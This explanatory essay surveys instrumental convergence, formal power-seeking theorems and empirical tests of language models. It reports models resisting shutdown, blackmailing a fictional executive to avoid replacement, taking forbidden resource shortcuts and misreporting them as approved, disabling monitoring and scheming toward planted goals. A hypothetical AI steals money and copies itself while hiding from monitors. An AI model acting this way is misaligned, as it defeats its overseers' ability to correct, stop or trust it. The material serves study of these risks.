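A system can have reason to gather resources and stay in operation even if its goal has nothing to do with either. An AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and it would prove none after its developers switched it off. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued because they help achieve something else. If the pattern holds, developers could predict some of what a system with the wrong goal would do, even without knowing what that goal is.

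### Many goals, the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers deliberately counteract them. Systems that seek goals would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm to themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their own goals.

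The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. He defined a convergent instrumental value as something that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things, and listed self-preservation, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a system won't come to share human values just by becoming more intelligent.

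Ngo and colleagues quote a short version of this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot with no fear of death would still avoid being switched off on the way to the café if it predicted that the coffee wouldn't arrive otherwise.

To get from there to a serious danger, the argument needs several steps:

- The system has learned a goal and chooses actions by predicting whether they will help to achieve it.
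- The goal is broad enough for extra resources and continued operation to be useful.
- By the standard of that goal, gaining them is worth the cost and the risk of failure.
- The system seeks so much that people lose control, and nothing else it cares about prevents this.
- Developers fail to find and remove the tendency before the system has a chance to act on it.

The coffee robot's goal is not broad, because survival is useful to it only until the coffee arrives. Ngo and colleagues give several reasons to expect broader goals in more capable systems. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English but also followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned something general about following instructions. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler for a network to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time". And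 developers may train systems directly on long projects, such as scientific research or running a large organisation.

The French example is modest evidence that systems learn broad goals, since a request in French is no more ambitious than the same request in English. Training on long projects is a more direct reason to expect broad goals, because a system can't do well on such projects without planning far ahead.

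### Resources as a means and as an end

Ngo and colleagues describe two ways in which a trained system could come to seek resources. In the first, the system has some other goal and works out that money, computing power or influence would help with it. In the second, the system values resources for their own sake. Many real tasks require an agent to acquire something before it can do anything else, so training on a wide range of tasks could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources.

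Training on more tasks usually weakens accidental links between a cue and the reward, because a cue that predicts reward in one task won't predict it in the next. But resources are useful in so many tasks that the link between resources and reward could survive. The agent in Keys and Chests is a small-scale example of an agent pursuing a means as an end, because it kept collecting keys that opened nothing.

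Once resources stop being useful, an agent that wants them only as a means should behave differently from one that values them for themselves. Suppose a system has to finish a report by noon. If it wants computing power only to finish the report, it has no reason to rent another server at 11:59. If training has taught it to value computing power for itself, it may rent the server anyway and keep renting servers after the report is done. Wanting resources as a means requires enough foresight to see how they would help. A system could learn to value them for themselves just because acquiring them went along with reward in training, so this could happen in a less capable system. Most of the theoretical work concerns resources as a means, and the evidence for resources as an end comes mainly from small games.

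Ngo and colleagues doubt that developers could stop a system from seeking power just by penalising the behaviour whenever they see it. Gaining power often leads to useful results, which training rewards. Penalising only the power-seeking that someone notices could teach the system to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

### The merge button

In a story by Shah and colleagues, an AI programmer whose goal is to get people to click "merge" seeks resources as a means to that goal. Everything seems to go well for a long time before the theft and bribery. The company gives the system internet access so that it can look things up. The system reads widely and becomes more useful, suggesting entire new libraries and applications. It also learns that it is a neural network, that researchers monitor it, and that they would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic.

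It therefore copies itself and steals the money only once it is confident that nobody will notice. It then pays people to click "merge", regardless of what the pull requests contain. Anyone who tries to stop the system finds their bank account empty and is harassed wherever they go online. Shah and colleagues add that a more ambitious version might wait until it had developed technology powerful enough to take over the world.

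Nobody rewarded the system for stealing, copying itself or keeping secrets, and it values these actions only as ways to get more clicks. The plan makes sense only because the goal has no limit. If the goal were only to get people to merge the current pull request, writing good code would nearly always be easier and safer than stealing.

In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during training to serve a different goal later, whereas the system in the story hides its intentions after training. Ngo and colleagues argue that a system might do this because high reward makes people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and makes gradient descent less likely to change its goals. Suppose the training signal is correct but the system has the wrong goal. If the system is short-sighted, it acts on that goal at once, scores badly, and training changes the goal. If it plans far ahead,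 it does whatever training rewards and keeps its goal through training. It then behaves exactly like a system with the intended goal throughout training, and the rewards reinforce the wrong goal that led it to behave well. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which similar behaviour often survived safety training in the largest language models tested. The researchers had taught those models to misbehave after a certain date, so the result is evidence that such behaviour can persist, but not that ordinary training produces it.

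### What optimal agents tend to do

Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals, so testing it requires some way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed one for environments with finitely many states and actions, where a goal is a reward function that gives each state a number. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over a range of reward functions $R$:

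$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can get from $s$ onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

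For example, suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power of its current state is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve various goals, not necessarily power over anyone.

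Turner and colleagues make claims about "most" goals by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible order. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of every possible future after another. Then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many of these orders favour the first action as favour the second. A related theorem shows that agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to end up in the part of the environment that offers more places to stay.

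Shutdown usually appears in these models as a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one that survives can reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to those situations make it best to stay alive, even though most look nothing like Pac-Man's real score.

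The theorems are about optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues also found an environment where seeking power is not optimal under most reward functions. They prove that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, but only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained system may not have its training reward as a goal at all, which leaves open how these results apply to learned goals.

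### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar applied this approach to the training-compatible goals, $G_T$, under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals and then faces a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. From there, it can reach only states that it never visited in training.

Shutting down pays the agent a reward of $r_{\text{off}}$ once. The other states include some that the agent can keep returning to, which pay their reward on every visit. Let $r_s$ be the reward for such a state and $V_s$ the number of visits the agent can expect to make, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the agent is patient enough for $V_s$ to be greater than 1. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, then, leaving ties aside,

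$$r_{\text{off}} \;\ge\; V_s\, r_s \;>\; r_s$$

Swapping these two rewards gives a second goal. Under this goal, shutting down gives a reward of $r_s$, and returning again and again to the other state gives $V_s\, r_{\text{off}}$. Since $V_s\, r_{\text{off}} > r_{\text{off}} > r_s$, an agent with the second goal avoids shutdown. The agent didn't visit either state in training, so the swap doesn't change the rewards it received in training, and both goals belong to $G_T$.

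If the agent can return repeatedly to $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that don't. The versions are all different, because each gives the high reward to a different state. There are therefore at least $n$ goals that avoid shutdown for every goal that favours it, and the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, which the agent can enter in one step and stay in. Staying in a state with reward $r$ is worth $r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = r/(1-\gamma)$ from the moment the agent arrives. The rewards 8, 3, 2 and 1 can go to shutdown and the three states in 24 different orders. These are one order and its three swapped versions, with a discount factor of 0.5, which makes staying worth twice the reward:

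| Reward for shutdown | A | B | C | Value of shutting down | Best value of staying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | Shut down |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 16 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 16 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 | Stay on |

Shutdown has the reward of 8 in 6 of the 24 orders, and the agent shuts down in those. In the other 18, one of the states has the reward of 8 and the agent stays there. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of the orders, exactly the minimum that the theorem guarantees for $n = 3$. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a state is worth ten times its reward. Even if shutdown gives 8, the agent can get 30 by staying in the state with a reward of 3, so it avoids shutdown in all 24 orders. This happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.625, the value at which staying in that state is worth exactly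 8.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem counts goals, but the count gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each goal in $G_T$. Krakovna and Kramar assume this for simplicity. Networks tend to learn some goals more easily than others, and developers try to favour good ones.

A similar argument works if training is somewhat biased towards goals that favour shutdown. Suppose it makes each of these goals up to $k$ times as likely as each of its swapped versions. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least $n/(n+k)$. If $k$ is 10, this minimum is 23 per cent with three states to stay in and 99 per cent with a thousand. The result is therefore fairly robust to moderate bias in a large environment. But if training reliably teaches a system to accept shutdown even in new situations, $k$ could be enormous and the theorem would guarantee almost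 nothing.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the new situation is completely separate from training. If the agent can reach a state it knows from training, swapping that state's reward could change which actions would have been best in training, so the swapped goal might not belong to $G_T$. In the example, suppose training has fixed the reward for C at 1. The other three rewards can then be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways, and with a discount factor of 0.5 the agent avoids shutdown in four of them. A similar problem arises if the agent could have reached the new states during training but never did, because its choice not to go there is evidence about how it values them.

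The agent's choice also depends on how far away the rewards are. In the example, the agent can enter A, B or C immediately. If getting there took ten extra unrewarded steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would shut down in all 24 orders, because a reward that far off is worth almost nothing to it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would still avoid shutdown in all 24.

The last important assumption is that no reward is negative. Suppose the rewards are −8, −3, −2 and −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in even the best state gives the agent a total discounted reward of at most −10, while shutting down gives at least −8, so the agent shuts down however the rewards are assigned to the states. Negative rewards can occur in practice, since developers often subtract a little reward at every step to encourage an agent to finish quickly.

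The sign matters only because shutdown pays just once in Krakovna and Kramar's model. In the model by Turner and colleagues, the agent remains in the shutdown state and keeps collecting its reward. The two models give quite different results for the same example:

| Rewards | Discount factor | Orders that avoid shutdown if it pays once | Orders that avoid shutdown if it pays forever |
|---|---|---|---|
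| 8, 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 8, 3, 2, 1 | 0.9 | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| −8, −3, −2, −1 | 0.9 | None | 18 of 24 |

Neither model is obviously right for a real system. An agent that cares about the state of the world may care about what happens after it shuts down, which would make it closer to the model in which reward continues forever. An agent that cares only about its own future experience of reward is closer to the other model.

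### When acceptance of shutdown survives a change

Krakovna and Kramar's result is about agents in completely unfamiliar situations. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) asked whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment, for whatever reason, will still do so in a similar one.

Their first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. If every policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one shuts down within $N$ steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best one shuts down within $N + 1$ steps on average. Environments are similar when they offer similar rewards and the same actions have similar consequences.

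Gunter and colleagues call one exception "playing dead". The changed environment may contain a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An agent might go there, remain inactive for a long time and then resume what it was doing. All nearly optimal policies may then avoid real shutdown forever, no matter how small the change that created the state. The theorem therefore requires shutdown to be clearly different from every other state.

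A second result applies to systems with a fixed policy, including language models. It gives an upper bound on how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as inputs become less like those used in testing.

Gunter and colleagues list several limits of their results. The changes these results cover may be too small to matter. An agent that eventually shuts down can still resist before then. An environment that gives every action a tiny chance of causing shutdown also satisfies their definition without being safe in any useful sense. The first result requires a known reward function, so it doesn't help if the agent has learned a different goal. But it does rule out one pessimistic reading of the earlier theorems, that any change at all could make a well-behaved agent resist shutdown.

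### Whether power is worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to gather resources.

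Some people reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. The answer is convincing for downsides such as breaking a promise or hurting someone, which matter only to an agent that cares about them, but less so for delay and the risk of failure. Most goals give an agent a reason to reduce delay and risk, and a more capable agent can do so.

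Gallow then granted Bostrom's starting point and imagined an agent with desires chosen at random from all possible ones. Each desire assigns every possible outcome a number for how good it would be. Such an agent favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concluded that these three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

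The preference for more choices may matter more than this suggests. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome directly and 99 others only by building a tool first. If its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two outcomes. But there is a 99% chance that its favourite of all 100 outcomes needs the tool. If building the tool has no drawbacks, nearly every such agent will build it.

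Readers of an early draft similarly argued that most random goals would favour more control over the future, so agents would seek power early. In reply, Gallow was not at all confident about what agents with random desires would do in the decision under discussion. In another exchange, Gallow found it hard to say which of the biases would prevail when they conflict, and asked critics who disliked the assumption of random desires to propose a better one. This challenge is reasonable because a claim about what most agents will do depends on how likely each goal is.

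Other philosophers have attacked different parts of the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the two main kinds of account don't support the dangerous conclusion. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals, which conflicts with both Bostrom and Gallow. In deceptive alignment, a system has two reasons to behave well in training, to protect its goal and to get people to deploy it. The 2025 paper's argument would remove only the first.

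### What can be proved without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in Bostrom's idea. In the paper's model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead to final outcomes, and chance affects some of these outcomes. The agent's position determines which probability distributions over the outcomes it can bring about, and it has more power when that set is larger. Tarsney assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, that none of its possible final goals is ruled out in advance, and that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite.

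There are several ways for one set to be larger than another, and they lead to predictions of different strength:

| What the more powerful position offers | Prediction for an agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and more | More likely than not to choose it |
| A way to shift the odds in any direction from everything the other position offers | Practically certain to choose it |
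| The first kind of advantage, but only after swapping some outcomes for others | At least as likely as not to choose it |
| The second kind of advantage, but only after swapping some outcomes for others | More likely than not to choose it |

Survival usually offers the first kind of advantage over destruction, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. Free information does too, since an agent can always ignore it. Money or computing power could offer the second kind if it made the agent more effective at everything, though Tarsney considers this a large idealisation. An agent may also give something up or take a risk to gain power, which partly answers Gallow's objection.

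Real choices rarely look like this, because each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that in such cases no single measure of power can predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others.

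An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which rules that outcome out, because the second leads to it a sixth of the time. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second option, which raises its chance of success from a third to a half. Neither option gives more power in general, so any prediction of which one an agent will take has to depend on what it wants.

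Tarsney argues that the thesis is most informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any goal-directed agent would have reason to seek such power, unless it could already expect to do very well without it or the drawbacks were very large. Where many powerful agents constrain one another, seeking power is risky and the thesis predicts much less.

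An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and leaves open whether training could reliably give them harmless ones.

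### How much power, and at what price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even an agent that pursues power may pursue far too little of it to threaten humanity. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems will want power so strongly, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

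Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a nation-state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

Thorstad finds no proof of this stronger claim in the work of Turner and colleagues. Avoiding shutdown makes a system harder to stop if it is already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't mean the system is trying to do so. In the example with A, B and C, the agent only has to choose a room to stay in, and nobody is harmed. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is also useful to a system whose goal is to save the whales.

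Another objection is to the way the theorems count states. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has ten states and the agent can otherwise stay in A, B or C, the highest of 13 random rewards will be in Dreamland 77 per cent of the time. By the logic of the theorems, most agents should go there voluntarily. If they would, the danger is easy to avoid. They might instead see all ten states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent will do.

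Researchers can often describe the same situation with ten states or with one, which is a serious problem for any argument that depends on how many states a model contains. Tarsney's simplest argument for survival doesn't depend on that number. If a surviving agent can still do everything that shutdown would achieve, it loses nothing by surviving. But the argument works only if the agent gives up nothing to avoid shutdown, and it predicts only a preference for survival, which could be weak.

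Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent from the swapped goals. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but a decent upbringing makes those values very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list allows many more swaps without making a crime much more likely. In terms of the earlier bound, Thorstad expects training to make $k$ very large. That seems plausible for choices that training covered well. But Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns outcomes that training didn't cover, so a large $k$ would have to come from good values generalising to new situations.

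Thorstad expects the goals that language models learn to generalise fairly well. Many of the known cases of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems, whereas language models learn from text about nearly every area of life. GPT-4o was asked whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, and it explained why this would be a mistake. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave good moral reasons.

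These answers show that the model understands what people want, but training selects goals for the reward they earn. Ngo and colleagues make this point about future systems. Late in its training, OpenAI's o3 sometimes noted that breaking a promise was deceptive and then broke it to satisfy the grader.

Ngo and colleagues agree with Thorstad that a system could learn several goals at once and that good ones might restrain bad ones, but they worry that this restraint could fail as the system gets better at finding new strategies. Suppose its goals are to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its concept of honesty differs slightly from ours. Some of the many strategies it can find will probably count as honest by its standard but not by ours. The goal of making money gives it a reason to search for those strategies, whereas Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank don't have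 to withstand such a search.

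## Tests of current models for self-preserving and resource-seeking behaviour

Language models now work as agents with access to company files, budgets and servers, so researchers can check whether they break rules to gain resources or stay in operation. They give a model a task in which such behaviour would help, then count how often it occurs. But a count doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose an agent is analysing data on a rented server and blocks the server's scheduled shutdown. There are at least four possible explanations:

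- **A learned goal.** Training gave the model a goal beyond the assigned task, such as survival. It should resist shutdown even after it has finished the analysis.
- **A means to the assigned task.** The model needs the server to finish the analysis. It should stop resisting once the work is done, or if keeping the server on wouldn't help.
- **Role-play.** The situation resembles a story about a rogue AI, and the model plays the part. It should behave differently if the same choice comes up in a duller setting.
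- **Misunderstanding.** The model thinks its user wants the server to stay on. Clearer instructions should solve the problem.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Training may also have taught the model to value finishing tasks more than obeying the rules around them. That goal would also be unintended, though different from survival, and most tests can't distinguish it from an ordinary effort to do the job.

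### Shortcuts in office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that an office might give a remote assistant. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which was against the rules in most versions. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit an analysis from a machine that will soon shut down, and can interfere with the shutdown. Agents came across the shortcut in the files and tools they used, and the prompts never suggested it.

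Each model attempted eight variants of every task three times, which made 1,680 runs. An automatic scorer checked what the agent had done, regardless of the reasons it gave. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of these cases. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. The other eight models averaged 2.2 per cent, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took a shortcut. The gap between the Gemini models and the rest was 14.8 percentage points, but with so few tasks and models, the plausible range is 3.4 to 28.4 points.

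Each variant had 210 runs. The published totals and differences give these counts:

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Critical task with "existential" wording added | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
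| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative about motives. Agents were free to take the shortcut in both variants, but they did so in 17 runs when it helped with the task and in one when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that they took shortcuts as a means to the assigned task. An agent that valued credits or running time for their own sake would have had a reason to take the useless shortcuts too. The evidence against such a goal is only moderate, though, because a shortcut that didn't help with the task may not have offered much else either.

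Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate at which agents took the shortcut from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent (37 of 210 runs). In the budget task, for example, the team was 900 credits short. Scaling down its services reduced the shortfall to 500, but an extension would take 72 hours to process and the service would slow down in six. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

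Role-play explains these results less well. If the models had been acting out a drama, higher stakes should have encouraged them, but neither the critical task nor the "existential" wording increased the rate. With so few cases, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also searched the models' text for signs that the models thought they were being tested. They found 11 clear cases, and the agent didn't take the shortcut in ten of them. The search would have missed any model that suspected a test without saying so in its text.

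Misunderstanding may explain some of the cases, since vague rules raised the count from 4 to 14. But an audit of the 86 cases confirmed that 83 were shortcuts aimed at completing the task, and in 69 of the 83 the agent had opened a document that set out the relevant policy or limits. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first. AI models did most of the classifying, and some agents may not have understood the documents they opened.

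A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again with the official route blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the blocked route. The reminder may have cleared up a misunderstanding or given more weight to a rule the models already understood. The effect of the reporting option is easier to interpret, because it gave the models another way to complete the task, which they used in 14 of the 18 runs.

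Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", which could be deception or a careless summary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no good evidence that any model was carrying out a coherent plan against its users. They caution that their test records behaviour and can't identify a model's underlying goals.

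### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found much higher rates when they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

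The prompts in those runs did not tell the models to accept the shutdown. When Palisade included a request to comply in the user's message, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent. However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions. Palisade tested the instruction in both the user's message and the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, so the two figures may come from different versions of the experiment.

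Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published in July 2025 in response to Palisade's first results, argues that the models were unsure which instruction came first. The user had asked them to solve the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. The researchers built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

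| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Trying to save its answers before shutting down counted as non-compliance, so the 7 per cent in the first row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. With the clearer instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini each also complied in all 500 runs. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Google DeepMind tried them in its own environment, so a small change in wording can matter a lot.

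The last row is strong evidence that resistance was a means to completing the assigned task. A model with a goal of survival would lose just as much by shutting down after the maths as during it, yet Gemini always complied once it had submitted its answers. The third row is consistent with both this explanation and the model misunderstanding its instructions, because an instruction that puts shutdown first removes any confusion but also changes what the model has to do to satisfy the user.

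Gemini's reasoning suggests that some runs involved something like role-play. With no advance instruction, its reasoning in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When it had been warned about shutdown, this rose to 89 per cent, though there were far fewer non-compliant runs. A model that treats the task as a puzzle may bypass the shutdown because that seems to be the point of the puzzle.

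These results don't rule out a weak preference for survival, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. A weak preference might also go undetected when clear instructions override it. According to Chin, Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. A survival goal would explain this, but a model that never runs again also can't finish its maths problems, so the models might have resisted in order to complete the task.

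In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the models recognised that shutdown would get in the way of their goal, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, but cared more about following explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of this reasoning, "shutdown would stop me finishing this task", from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training has produced. The researcher thought the narrow form was enough to explain the results. The reader saw no need for a separate general tendency, since a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to a wider range of tasks.

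The experiment gives no sign of a learned goal of survival. But a system that resists shutdown only to finish its work could still be hard to stop if the work is long and its instructions leave gaps. Thorstad is less worried, and points out that continuing the maths test would have harmed nobody. An agent that bypasses a shutdown in that situation might accept one when its actions would cause a catastrophe.

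### Blackmail in an invented company

Lynch and colleagues gave models a much stronger reason to resist in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study of 16 models from several developers. Each model had an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Chin reports that most of the models engaged in blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed less harmful options.

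The scenario can't distinguish a goal of surviving from a goal of completing the assigned task, since shutdown would also have ended the model's work. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the blackmail, because an explicit instruction not to blackmail reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Role-play is a more plausible explanation here than in the office tasks. An executive with a secret and a machine hours from shutdown are familiar elements of fiction, and the model had little to do except use what it had found. But Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test. A model knowingly playing along with a fictional scenario would probably do the opposite. However, a model can take on a role without recognising the scene as fiction, since pretraining teaches it to continue stories from the inside.

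Later training gives some support to that possibility. In a follow-up study that Chin describes, Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models blackmail rarely or never in the original test. If the stories contributed to the drop, the model's idea of what an AI would do was probably one cause of the original blackmail. However, the principles may account for most of the drop, and the newer models may blackmail less because they recognise a famous test.

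In 2026, Anthropic ran a new set of simulations on models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. It separated cases of a model complying with a harmful request from cases of a model acting on its own motivation against the user's instructions, such as to protect another AI model.

Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which a model acts to save another model. The researchers suggested that models may have learned this from human writing, in which people often protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Saving another model doesn't obviously help an agent do its assigned task, so this behaviour is harder to explain as a means to that task. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say the scenarios put models under a specialised kind of pressure, so role-play is also a plausible explanation.

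### Sabotage in realistic settings

*Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman and colleagues, 2026) examines scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. The researchers used realistic scenarios that gave agents a reason to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, scheming was rare under realistic conditions but very sensitive to lines in the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently. This rate is not directly comparable with the 5.1 per cent in the office tasks, because an agent there could count as misbehaving without hiding anything or having a goal of its own.

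Chin describes a similar effect in 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs when it was strongly instructed to pursue a particular goal, and in less than 1 per cent without such instructions. In both studies, much of the motivation seems to have come from the prompt. A goal learned in training should have depended less on a few lines of text, although those lines could also bring out an existing tendency.

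*AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper, placed honeypots (tempting opportunities to misbehave) in four codebases that were in real use, and deliberately gave models a goal through a system prompt or planted documents. Models schemed at substantial rates for goals as different as environmental advocacy and promoting mechanical pencils. Whether a model had such a goal mattered more than what the goal was. The strength of the threat to the goal also had a large effect, while urgency had little.

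This is unusually direct evidence for part of the instrumental convergence argument, because very different goals led to the same kind of behaviour. But the researchers supplied the goals, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such goals. A model told to promote mechanical pencils may also infer that its developer wants it to go to great lengths, or that it should play the role of a fanatic.

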